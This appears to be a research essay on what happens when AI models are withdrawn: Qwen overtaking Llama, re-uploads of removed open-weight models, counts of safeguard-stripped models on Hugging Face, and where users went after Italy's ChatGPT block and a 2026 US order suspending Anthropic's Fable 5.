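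A fair test would project the model's earlier growth past the date of the ban and count only the excess. It would also need similar, unbanned models for comparison, because Hugging Face as a whole is growing. Its public model pages rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Researchers would also have to remove spam, which Lambert and Brand blame for most of an odd spike in derivatives in June 2024.

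### The succession from Llama to Qwen

Llama was Meta's family of open-weight language models, and Qwen is the family made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Lambert and Brand tracked how many of each month's new fine-tunes and adapters came from each family. They left out copies that people had merely repackaged to run on their own computers, and anything with five or fewer downloads. The dates matter for judging Meta's part in the change:

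| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral, a French company, peaks at 57% of new derivatives |
| January 2024 | Qwen has 1% |
| April to July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 |
| August 2024 | Meta peaks at 44% |
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5 |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 and Alibaba releases Qwen 3 |
| From May 2025 | Qwen has at least 40% and Meta about 10% |
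| February 2026 | Qwen reaches 69% and Meta has 11% |
| April 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark without publishing its weights |

Lambert and Brand consider Qwen 2.5 the turning point. Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads a year later, in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million and Llama 476 million.

Qwen's lead has since grown. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 by mid-August (Darth Sahara, *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, 2026), compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta (Fortune, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, 2026). Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, but Hugging Face counts just over 150,000 (TMTPost, *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, 2026). Hugging Face's figure is safer to use because Alibaba benefits from a higher count, although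 Alibaba may also be including derivatives on other sites.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* used a broader set of models, including image generators, and found a similar turn towards concentration in 2025, after downloads had spread across more and more developers until 2024. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14 percent of downloads, with DeepSeek ahead. The records leave out models deleted or made private before the data were collected, which is a serious gap for studying removals.

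Qwen took over from Llama as the usual starting point for new models, but other companies took much of the direct use. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, records how much text each one processes. Meta's share of the open-model total there fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that none of its models was in the monthly top ten. By January 2026 the leaders were DeepSeek, with 31.1 percent, and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, with 27.2 percent.

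### How much Meta's retreat explains

Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private cannot have caused the succession, because Qwen already had 69 percent of new derivatives two months earlier. Most of Meta's decline came while it was still releasing open weights. Its share had fallen from 44 percent to about 10 percent by around May 2025, a month after it released Llama 4 with open weights.

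They had good reasons to choose Qwen. Alibaba offered many models in many sizes, and small ones are cheap to adapt. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had as many downloads as all models from six rival developers combined. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, written in early 2026, calls Google's Gemma and other small alternatives major steps down in quality.

Meta partly retreated before April 2026, releasing few open models after Llama 4. This may have helped Qwen rise from about 40 percent to 69 percent. But Meta's share stayed near 10 percent throughout, so Qwen's later gains came from other families. A strong new Llama might still have won some of those developers. The 69 percent may also be a temporary high, since Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 that same month.

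The loss of developers may also have weakened Meta's reasons to publish open models. Interconnects argues that few companies have a financial reason to release open models and that Meta's strategy became hard to sustain once competing cost billions of dollars.

The period after April 2026 adds little evidence, because the gap between Meta's open releases was too short to show what a lasting closure would do. Fortune reported by mid-August that Meta had released another open model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say in September whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. In October it released Muse Spark Open. Lambert notes that the model's licence extends Meta's conditions to derivatives and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement.

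Meta also did not withdraw the older models. In May 2026, an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 still had more total downloads than any other model of its size. The case therefore shows what happens when a dominant model family stops improving fast enough, which is a weaker shock than losing access to it.

### One successor or many new forms

Schluter's criteria for an adaptive radiation are common ancestry, a match between form and environment, traits that are useful in that environment, and unusually rapid splitting. Before Qwen became the main parent of new models, it was a small rival of Llama, not a descendant. Even Qwen's own derivatives have no single common ancestor in Laufer and colleagues' classification, which treats different sizes of a Qwen release as separate base models with separate trees.

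Form matches use to some extent. DeepSeek has 47 percent of downloads among models with more than 250 billion weights, and Qwen has 44 percent among those with fewer than 10 billion. But these are two established families dividing the market. Most derivatives show no sign of being useful to many people. Wallstreetcn reports that 85.6 percent of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5 percent of models account for 99.2 percent of all downloads. This is weak evidence about usefulness, because a rarely downloaded model may still serve its maker well. But a count of derivatives greatly exaggerates how many forms have found a niche. On rapid splitting, none of these studies shows that the number of derivatives rose faster because Meta had pulled back.

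Incumbent replacement fits better if each model counts as a species. Models become outdated quickly, and developers choosing new ones to build on increasingly picked Qwen. The fit is imperfect because the old Llama models were still available and Qwen was competing with them directly.

Open models have produced something closer to a radiation. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, thousands of people made adapters and fine-tunes of it, many for particular artistic styles. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 percent to more than 50 percent. These derivatives had a common ancestor, appeared quickly and attracted users, although it is debatable whether each style counts as a separate niche. The burst began with the release of a model that people could adapt cheaply, and it did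 not depend on the removal of an earlier one.

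## How copies and derivatives outlast a removed model, and what oversight they lose

Deleting an open-weight model's official page leaves existing copies working but makes the model harder to find. How much harder depends mainly on whether people had already copied it to other pages, compressed it or built it into applications.

### The leak of Meta's first LLaMA weights

Meta did not intend the general public to have LLaMA, the first model in its Llama family. From 24 February 2023, researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. A week later, a link to all four appeared on the message board 4chan.

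The link was for BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other. No central server holds the file, so Meta had nobody to ask to delete it. CyberScoop reported that several such links were soon circulating, and that someone had proposed adding one to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

Meta could still act against websites. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project it accused of hosting the weights or helping people download them. GitHub applied the notice to 403 project pages because Meta's agent had reviewed a sample of the project's copies and alleged that all or most infringed in the same way.

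One letter could therefore cover hundreds of pages on a large site, but it had no effect on BitTorrent or private copies. Nobody measured how many people kept using the leaked weights. That number soon mattered less, because Meta released Llama 2 to the public that July.

### What remained of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train it contained hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* reports that the observatory called on legitimate sites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero (2023) that it was too late to take the model back, because many people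 had it on their own machines.

Runway's page for the model disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the page had recorded more than 6 million downloads in the previous month, the most of any image generator on the site. Companies had already been asked, for the article, why they hosted the model. Hugging Face said it had not removed the page, and Runway did not reply. The article welcomes the removal but reports that Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives.

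By 7 September, a community account on Hugging Face had posted its own copy. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.98 million downloads of that copy in January 2025, 3.77 million in April and 2.36 million in November. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), the site publishes downloads either for the last month or for all time. An all-time total can't fall, so these figures must be monthly. The copy was therefore getting roughly 40 to 60 percent as many monthly downloads as Runway's page had before it disappeared.

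The missing downloads do not measure how much use the removal stopped. Some people would have chosen other copies, and others would have moved to newer models anyway. In *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, another re-upload, ZXC172 describes the model as several major generations out of date. The count also includes repeat downloads by the same people, because software on a newly rented computer usually has to download the file again.

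Other versions remained available elsewhere. In September 2025 Hugging Face still listed Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a conversion for Apple's software. DeepInfra offered the model as an online service to logged-in customers through its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page.

The removal broke software that fetched the model from Runway's address. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help because the page returned an error and the licence agreement would not open. A reply recommended the community copy, which had the same content, so changing the address would probably have fixed the software.

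Retiring a hosted model causes more trouble, because developers have to switch to a different model that may reject their old settings. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source projects that switched models after a shutdown. Something broke in 63 percent of the switches from Anthropic models, 29 percent from Google models and 19 percent from OpenAI models. One application that relied on a retired model identified every dog as a golden retriever.

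Copies can spread even when a model is public only briefly. Microsoft deleted its language model WizardLM 2 a few hours after releasing it in April 2024, because its researchers had missed a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded it, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

### Three counts of models without safeguards

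People can remove the safeguards from weights they have downloaded. Three studies have tried to count the modified models on Hugging Face, most recently 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages where the site stores models and datasets) by searching for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and going through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published.

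OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates. It rejected 30 percent as irrelevant, which left 12,360:

- 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets for training models to behave harmfully

No person checked GPT-5's decisions, and 10a Labs did not estimate its error rate. The total counts repositories, so five compressed versions of one model count as five.

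Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had earlier identified 11,598 models that appeared to lack safeguards, using a different method. They collected 17,104 text models and linked them to their parent models and training datasets. If a model's page does not mention safeguards but its training data consists of harmful answers, the model probably has none. They trained a neural network to make such inferences using 2,436 models they had already labelled, half with safeguards and half without. They then tested a sample of 84 models that the network had classed as lacking safeguards. These models answered 69 percent of harmful requests, compared with 23 percent for models with safeguards.

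| Study | Total | Period covered | Main difference in what it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | March 2022 to July 2025 | Includes models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Up to September 2025 | Search terms include "roleplay", which can bring in models with intact safeguards |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | January 2024 to March 2026 | Limited to deliberate removal, but includes datasets |

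The difference between 11,598 and 12,360 does not measure growth, because Lin and colleagues started almost two years earlier and included unmodified base models, such as one from Mistral that had no moderation to remove. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a later, lower figure of more than 6,500 in July 2026, but this covers only models tagged as lacking safeguards.

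Compressed copies make up most of these repositories in both of the larger studies, at 75 percent of Lin and colleagues' total and 66 percent of 10a Labs'.

### Why repackaging matters more than new models

Different people mostly make the original models and compress them. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that made originals and at least 1,011 that compressed them, and only 24 percent of the makers did both. Most makers published only one model. Compression is much more concentrated: three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies, and the busiest takes requests from the public.

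Each original model has an average of 2.4 compressed copies. One maker, whose 192 models account for about 1,800 copies, raises that average considerably. Without that maker, the average is about 1.9, and some originals may have no copies. But when other accounts have copied a model, those copies stay online after the maker's page for it is deleted.

Deleting a repackager's account may not take its models out of circulation either. Hugging Face no longer lists the second-largest repackager, which had published 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs says copies of these models persist elsewhere, but it does not report how many it could still find.

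A firmer figure comes from Lin and colleagues, who searched five other hosting sites for the same models under the same makers' names and found 3,826 of them, or 33 percent. Deleting those models from Hugging Face would not remove them from the public web. Deleting the other two-thirds might have a larger effect, although the search would have missed renamed copies.

Compression also lets more people use models, because the smaller files run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a model without safeguards. Of these, 43 percent mention Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a personal computer, and 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

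The timing also suggests that convenience matters more than the supply of new originals. The number of new applications began to climb faster in mid-2025, as Ollama matured, but the output of originals did not jump until November. This is only a correlation, and developers may have been building more AI applications of every kind.

### What the numbers leave out

None of these counts measures how much people use the models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across his whole collection, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. Ten models, led by the Mistral base model, account for nearly half of those. The second total is about four times the first, probably because Lin and colleagues included popular models from which nobody had removed anything.

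WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* calls the evidence about use on private computers anecdotal. One example is a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used a model without safeguards to research explosives. Online services leave more of a trace, and Lin and colleagues found an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that ran on two of these models.

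Researchers also disagree about what share of applications is malicious. 10a Labs put it at 25 percent, based on classifications by GPT-5 or a similar automatic process. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 229 applications, and they judged only 14, or 6 percent, malicious. The studies used different definitions and samples, and neither established how many people used the applications or what harm followed.

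### Which powers of oversight a copy loses

The original developer loses all four powers of oversight over any copy it does not host. The powers others still have depend on where the copy is.

| Power | On a private computer | On a public hosting site | Behind an online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Nobody outside can | The site can count downloads but cannot see use | The service can see requests |
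| Limit | Only through safeguards left in the weights | The site can restrict who downloads | The service can refuse requests and close accounts |
| Correct | Only if the user installs a new version | The uploader can replace the file for future downloads | The service can switch to a repaired version |
| Recall | Nobody outside can | The site can delete its copy | The service can stop offering it |

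A derivative on a private computer therefore usually lacks all four. A hosting site can place some limits on a derivative and partly recall it, but only until somebody downloads it.

Downloading a model from a re-upload instead of its official page can also remove a small amount of monitoring. Sokhansanj notes that some developers require a login to download a model, while third parties who host the same model often do not. Some users also ignore the licence. Lin and colleagues identified 98 models without safeguards behind commercial and other web applications, and the applications were using 25 of them in breach of their licences.

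Corrections reach new users more easily than existing ones. Stability AI made later versions of Stable Diffusion much harder to misuse, but O'Brien and Hadero report that the older version was still built into other applications and was still the most popular model for explicit images. Users of a compressed copy also can't benefit from a repair to the original until the copy's maker repeats the compression.

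Hosting sites could use their remaining powers more than they do. In 2022 Hugging Face considered turning off the demonstration page and one-click deployment for GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, while leaving the model online. It eventually blocked all access, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. Lin and colleagues found that the site still relied on reports from users and only 17 percent of the models they identified had a warning label. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained.

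A model with an identifiable owner may still lack limits on its use. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned one with weakened safeguards. Venice.ai can set rules for customers of its own service, but other people have published 73 repackaged copies of the model that the company does not run.

Each additional developer who modifies a model also makes it harder to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues warn that a single person in a long chain of modifications can introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors, which are hidden responses that particular inputs trigger.

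### Derivatives that pose little risk

Most derivatives appear to be harmless, and losing oversight of those matters less. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. The rest include translation tools, image styles and compressed copies of models whose safeguards nobody meant to change.

Even models without safeguards can have ordinary uses. Most of the GitHub applications that Lin and colleagues examined were benign tools for private use, such as document processors and voice assistants. Some developers adapt models for medicine or computer security, where a cautious model may refuse legitimate questions. Casper and colleagues add that open weights let outside researchers study the safety of models close to the leading ones, such as DeepSeek-R1.

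Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives usually have shorter documentation than their parents, but there are exceptions. Apple's conversion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had a page explaining its different versions a year after the page from Runway, the original publisher, had gone. Users who chose the conversion got a derivative from a known company with better documentation than Runway still provided.

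### Releases, tools and withdrawals

The available evidence links the growth of models without safeguards to new releases and better tools. Sokhansanj found that their numbers jumped after major releases, including Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's first models that autumn. Growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable base models appeared. He judged this pattern from a chart without testing it statistically, but the other studies suggest the same link.

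10a Labs found that Chinese models accounted for 1 percent of new repositories for models with their safeguards removed in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Most were versions of Qwen, which Alibaba had not withdrawn. Qwen's share of ordinary derivatives rose over much the same period, so people who remove safeguards seem to work on whichever models are popular.

The largest jump in 10a Labs' data came after November 2025, when makers began using a program that automated their work. They published about 89 originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. The program can explain that increase without a withdrawal.

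The LLaMA leak is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues date the start of rapid growth to April 2023, the month after both the leak and Meta's takedown notice. The leak is the simpler explanation because it had just given many people their first chance to modify the model, though a supporter of the withdrawal thesis could credit the notice.

None of the three studies compared a withdrawn model with similar models that stayed available, so they could have missed a smaller effect of withdrawals. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have been a useful test, but Lin et al. and Sokhansanj both excluded image generators. Still, on present evidence, the claim that withdrawals cause a burst of less supervised derivatives is considerably weaker than the raw totals suggest.

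Withdrawals prompt people to save and re-upload models that are about to disappear or just have. People did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM 2, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they also did it with deepfake models that Civitai banned. In biological terms, the old form survives and no new ones are needed. Re-uploading can reduce oversight slightly, because people who once downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a company now get it from a community account with one listed member. But most of the oversight was lost when Runway first published the weights, because it could not monitor or recall the copies people downloaded.

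## Where users went when governments switched off hosted models

When a government blocks a hosted model, users have no copy of their own to run, but some may find a way around the block. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 while it kept running elsewhere. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. There are some measurements of what users did in both cases, but they are incomplete.

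### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing people's data in the country, according to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The block began on 1 April. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported that OpenAI refunded its Italian subscribers. Access returned in late April after the company responded to the authority's concerns.

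Italy acted suddenly and without its neighbours, so developers' activity in nearby countries gives some idea of what Italians would have done without the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They measured how Italians' activity changed from the week before the block to the week after, then subtracted the change in the other two countries, a method called difference-in-differences.

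The study's main result was that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two business days. That figure measures only how often developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a finished version of a program. On an average day 2.4 percent of them published one, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. There was no statistically significant change in their other activity or in any activity by unaffiliated developers. The effect on published programs had faded by the third business day.

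*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this study and came to a different conclusion. It added Spain and followed more than 36,000 users. In the first two business days, less experienced Italian developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce anything on a given day. Over four business days, the effect shrank to about 8 percent. Experienced developers' overall output did not change, but over the longer period they resolved fewer GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), which fits the idea that skilled programmers used ChatGPT mainly for debugging.

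Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users missed the errors 39 percent of the time. Models now write far better code, so a block today might well have the opposite effect. Holidays may also explain some of the result. Activity in Italy rose by only about 2 percent, and most of the 10 percent gap comes from a fall of about 8 percent in the comparison countries. The week after the block was the week before Easter, when many Spaniards take time off. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked GitHub activities that ChatGPT does not help with and concluded that seasonal causes were unlikely.

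### How Italians got round the block

The easiest way round the block was a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. Searches were 52 points above that estimate on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, and averaged 21 points above it over the working week. These are points on Google's relative scale of search interest, not percentages of the population.

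The researchers also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Ordinary Tor use barely changed, but use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to detect, rose by about 9 percent over the week. This is better evidence than searches that people acted, but it doesn't show that they reached ChatGPT. TechRadar also reported a jump in VPN downloads, although its figures came from AtlasVPN, which sells a VPN service.

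The extra VPN searches faded within three days. People may have stopped searching because they had found a way in, or because they had given up. The data on searches and Tor end on 7 April, so they leave out most of the block.

Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still using a model that OpenAI could monitor, limit, correct and recall, but the Italian authority had lost control over that use. Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so people probably bypassed the block more at home than at work. The study did not measure the use of rival chatbots or open-weight models, so it cannot show whether any Italians moved to less supervised alternatives.

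### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. The order was a letter from the Commerce Department, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. The stated reason was a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic said the bypass was minor.

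Anthropic also cut off American users, whom the order did not cover, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It kept all its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, so customers who lost Fable could switch to another Anthropic model.

Lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski consider this the first time a government enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls covered chips and the transfer of weights. Customers had no warning and usually no contractual remedy. Some businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

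The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos to selected American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

Fable came back with a new automatic filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. When it blocks a request, users are notified and get an answer from Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of a refusal. Subscribers on most plans could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it.

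People who waited for Fable returned to a model under closer supervision than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of bypasses.

### What the OpenRouter figures show

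*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online study of OpenRouter, has the most detailed evidence on where users went during the suspension. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The study concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The table gives each company's percentage of the text that users sent.

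| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (Fable launched, then suspended) | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

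The zeros for GLM are wrong, apparently because the table counts only the new model, GLM-5.2. Daily figures in the same study show that an older model, GLM-5.1, was handling about 63 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in early June, which works out to 1.3 to 1.8 percent of weekly traffic. With both models included, GLM ended the month at about 7 percent, a gain of 5 to 6 points.

The early shares of other companies may be slightly too high. The eight companies' shares add up to only 95 percent in the last week, but to almost exactly 100 percent in the first two weeks, which leaves no room for smaller suppliers.

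GLM's gain also began too late for the suspension to be the obvious cause. Over the first three days without Fable, GLM-5.1's traffic was below its usual level, even on the Monday. It then jumped from 50 billion tokens on 15 June to 232 billion on 16 June, the day GLM-5.2 first appeared in OpenRouter's traffic. Within three days, GLM-5.1's traffic had fallen back and GLM-5.2 was handling most GLM requests. The jump looks like the effect of a product launch, perhaps helped by Fable's absence.

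A new model's launch can move users on this scale even when no other model is withdrawn. *Quantitative Analysis* cites figures from the research organisation RAND that Chinese language models' share of the global market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of DeepSeek-R1's release in 2025. GLM-5.2 was also much cheaper than Fable. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that running the same set of tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2 and $5,631 with Fable.

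Anthropic lost 3.1 points of share measured from the week it launched Fable, but only 1.5 measured from the week before. From that earlier week, DeepSeek lost 6.8 points, Google 3.2 and Tencent 3.0, although nobody had withdrawn their models. GLM could have drawn its users from any of these companies, and the shares alone don't show which.

OpenRouter's users also did not move from American to Chinese companies as a group. The Chinese companies in the table were already ahead before Fable disappeared, and they had between 66 and 68 percent of traffic in all four weeks. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most-used models on the site in the week before his article of 16 June were all Chinese.

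### How many users fell back on older Claude models

No published figures show how much of Fable's traffic moved to Anthropic's older models, but the company's total suggests that many users stayed. Anthropic's models handled about 4.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week before Fable's launch, 5.95 trillion in launch week and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, after Fable was suspended. Traffic had fallen about 5 percent from launch week but was still more than a fifth higher than before the launch.

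This doesn't prove that the same people stayed. OpenRouter's total traffic grew by about a third over those weeks, so new requests from other customers could have hidden some departures. A better test would be to follow individual accounts that used Fable between 9 and 12 June and record which models they used the following week. OpenRouter and Anthropic could both do this for their own customers.

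After Fable returned, customers still spent more on Anthropic's older models. Willison (2026) reproduces July figures from Ramp, a payments company with data on 70,000 businesses. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models, and Fable for 8 percent. The seven models numbered 4.5 to 4.8 together accounted for almost 48 percent. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Fable's share later levelled off at about 11 percent. Analysts and investors told Hammond the main reasons were that Fable was expensive and older models could do most business tasks.

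Fable was never dominant in the sense of having the largest share of use. It was Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but customers had only three days to start depending on it before the suspension. The research company Forrester, which *Quantitative Analysis* cites, expected limited losses for this reason. The suspension is better evidence of what happens when a government removes the newest model than when it removes one people have used for years.

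### Whether the shift lasted

The share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points from June to July, reaching 43.5 percent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported a further rise to 43.8 percent in August.

Some spending may have moved to OpenAI for a few weeks. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on another company's card payments, reports that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July. The two companies together received 97.5 percent of identified AI spending in June and 97.8 percent in July. Among these customers, at least, any switching was probably between hosted American suppliers, with little loss of oversight.

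Anthropic's revenue followed a similar pattern. Hammond reports that growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. By August, his sources thought customers choosing a model cared less about political uncertainty than about price and performance.

These sources could miss the people most likely to have left. Ramp's figures cover American businesses, but the order targeted foreigners. Card payments also provide little information about people who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on computers they already owned.

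On OpenRouter, American companies continued to lose share after Fable came back. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent of traffic in January to 23 percent in the week of 20 July. In the June table, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had 33 percent before the order. The June figures leave out xAI and count only the text that users sent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the decline came before the suspension. Even so, the American companies' weekly traffic almost tripled between January and July.

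Investors seem to have doubted that Z.ai's advantage would last. Its shares rose more than 30 percent on the first trading day after the order, but fell 35 percent in two days in mid-July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another powerful open model. Taboga warns that other news affected share prices at the time, and share prices don't measure use. Still, an open model that gains users when a rival is withdrawn can lose them as soon as a better one comes out.

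### Why customers stay with a supplier

Switching costs are the time, money and lost work involved in moving to another supplier. Taboga lists several for AI models. A person's chat history and personal settings usually don't transfer. A company may have connected the model to its software, set access permissions, and written instructions and tests based on how the model behaves. Much of that work has to be redone for a different model. The suspension left customers' accounts and connections to Anthropic in place, so for many of them an older Claude model was the substitute with the lowest switching costs.

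Prices roughly indicate how much these costs once mattered. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when closed models handled about 80 percent of traffic. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90 percent of their performance. Customers were paying extra for better performance, for reliability, or to avoid the trouble of moving.

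By July 2026 most of OpenRouter's traffic had gone elsewhere, so switching costs clearly don't always keep users from leaving. Those costs are unusually low on OpenRouter, where a developer can often change models by changing a name in the code. Large savings can justify a more difficult move. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, even though no government had withdrawn Claude.

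Some customers also need a supplier they can hold responsible. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies often require written terms on how a company handles their data, records an auditor can inspect, and compensation if something goes wrong. Model weights downloaded from a website come with none of these. A Chinese hosted service can offer a contract, but Chinese law may require it to cooperate with state intelligence services. Such customers are more likely to choose another large hosted supplier or pay a trusted company to run an open model for them.

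A replacement must also have enough computers to serve the people who want it. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. If a model much more popular than Fable disappeared, smaller rivals might not be able to take all its users at once.

### Whether the order produced new models

Nobody could make derivatives of Fable, because Anthropic had never released its weights. A burst of new models would have had to come from replicas or from derivatives of other models. The clearest list of candidates comes from Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, who name three:

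- Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the company released under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it
- a model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, built on Alibaba's Qwen
- Fugu Ultra, which the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised as free from the risk of export controls

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the timing was no coincidence. The order probably influenced when and how these organisations presented their models. Z.ai's announcement referred to frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable". But GLM-5.2 was out by 15 June, three days after the order, and training a large model takes much longer than that, so the order can't have caused Z.ai to build it.

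Only one of the three launches, the Rio model, is identified as a derivative, and its parent was still available. Three is also too few to count as a burst when developers publish thousands of models every week. None of the sources compares the number of new derivatives before and after 12 June, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

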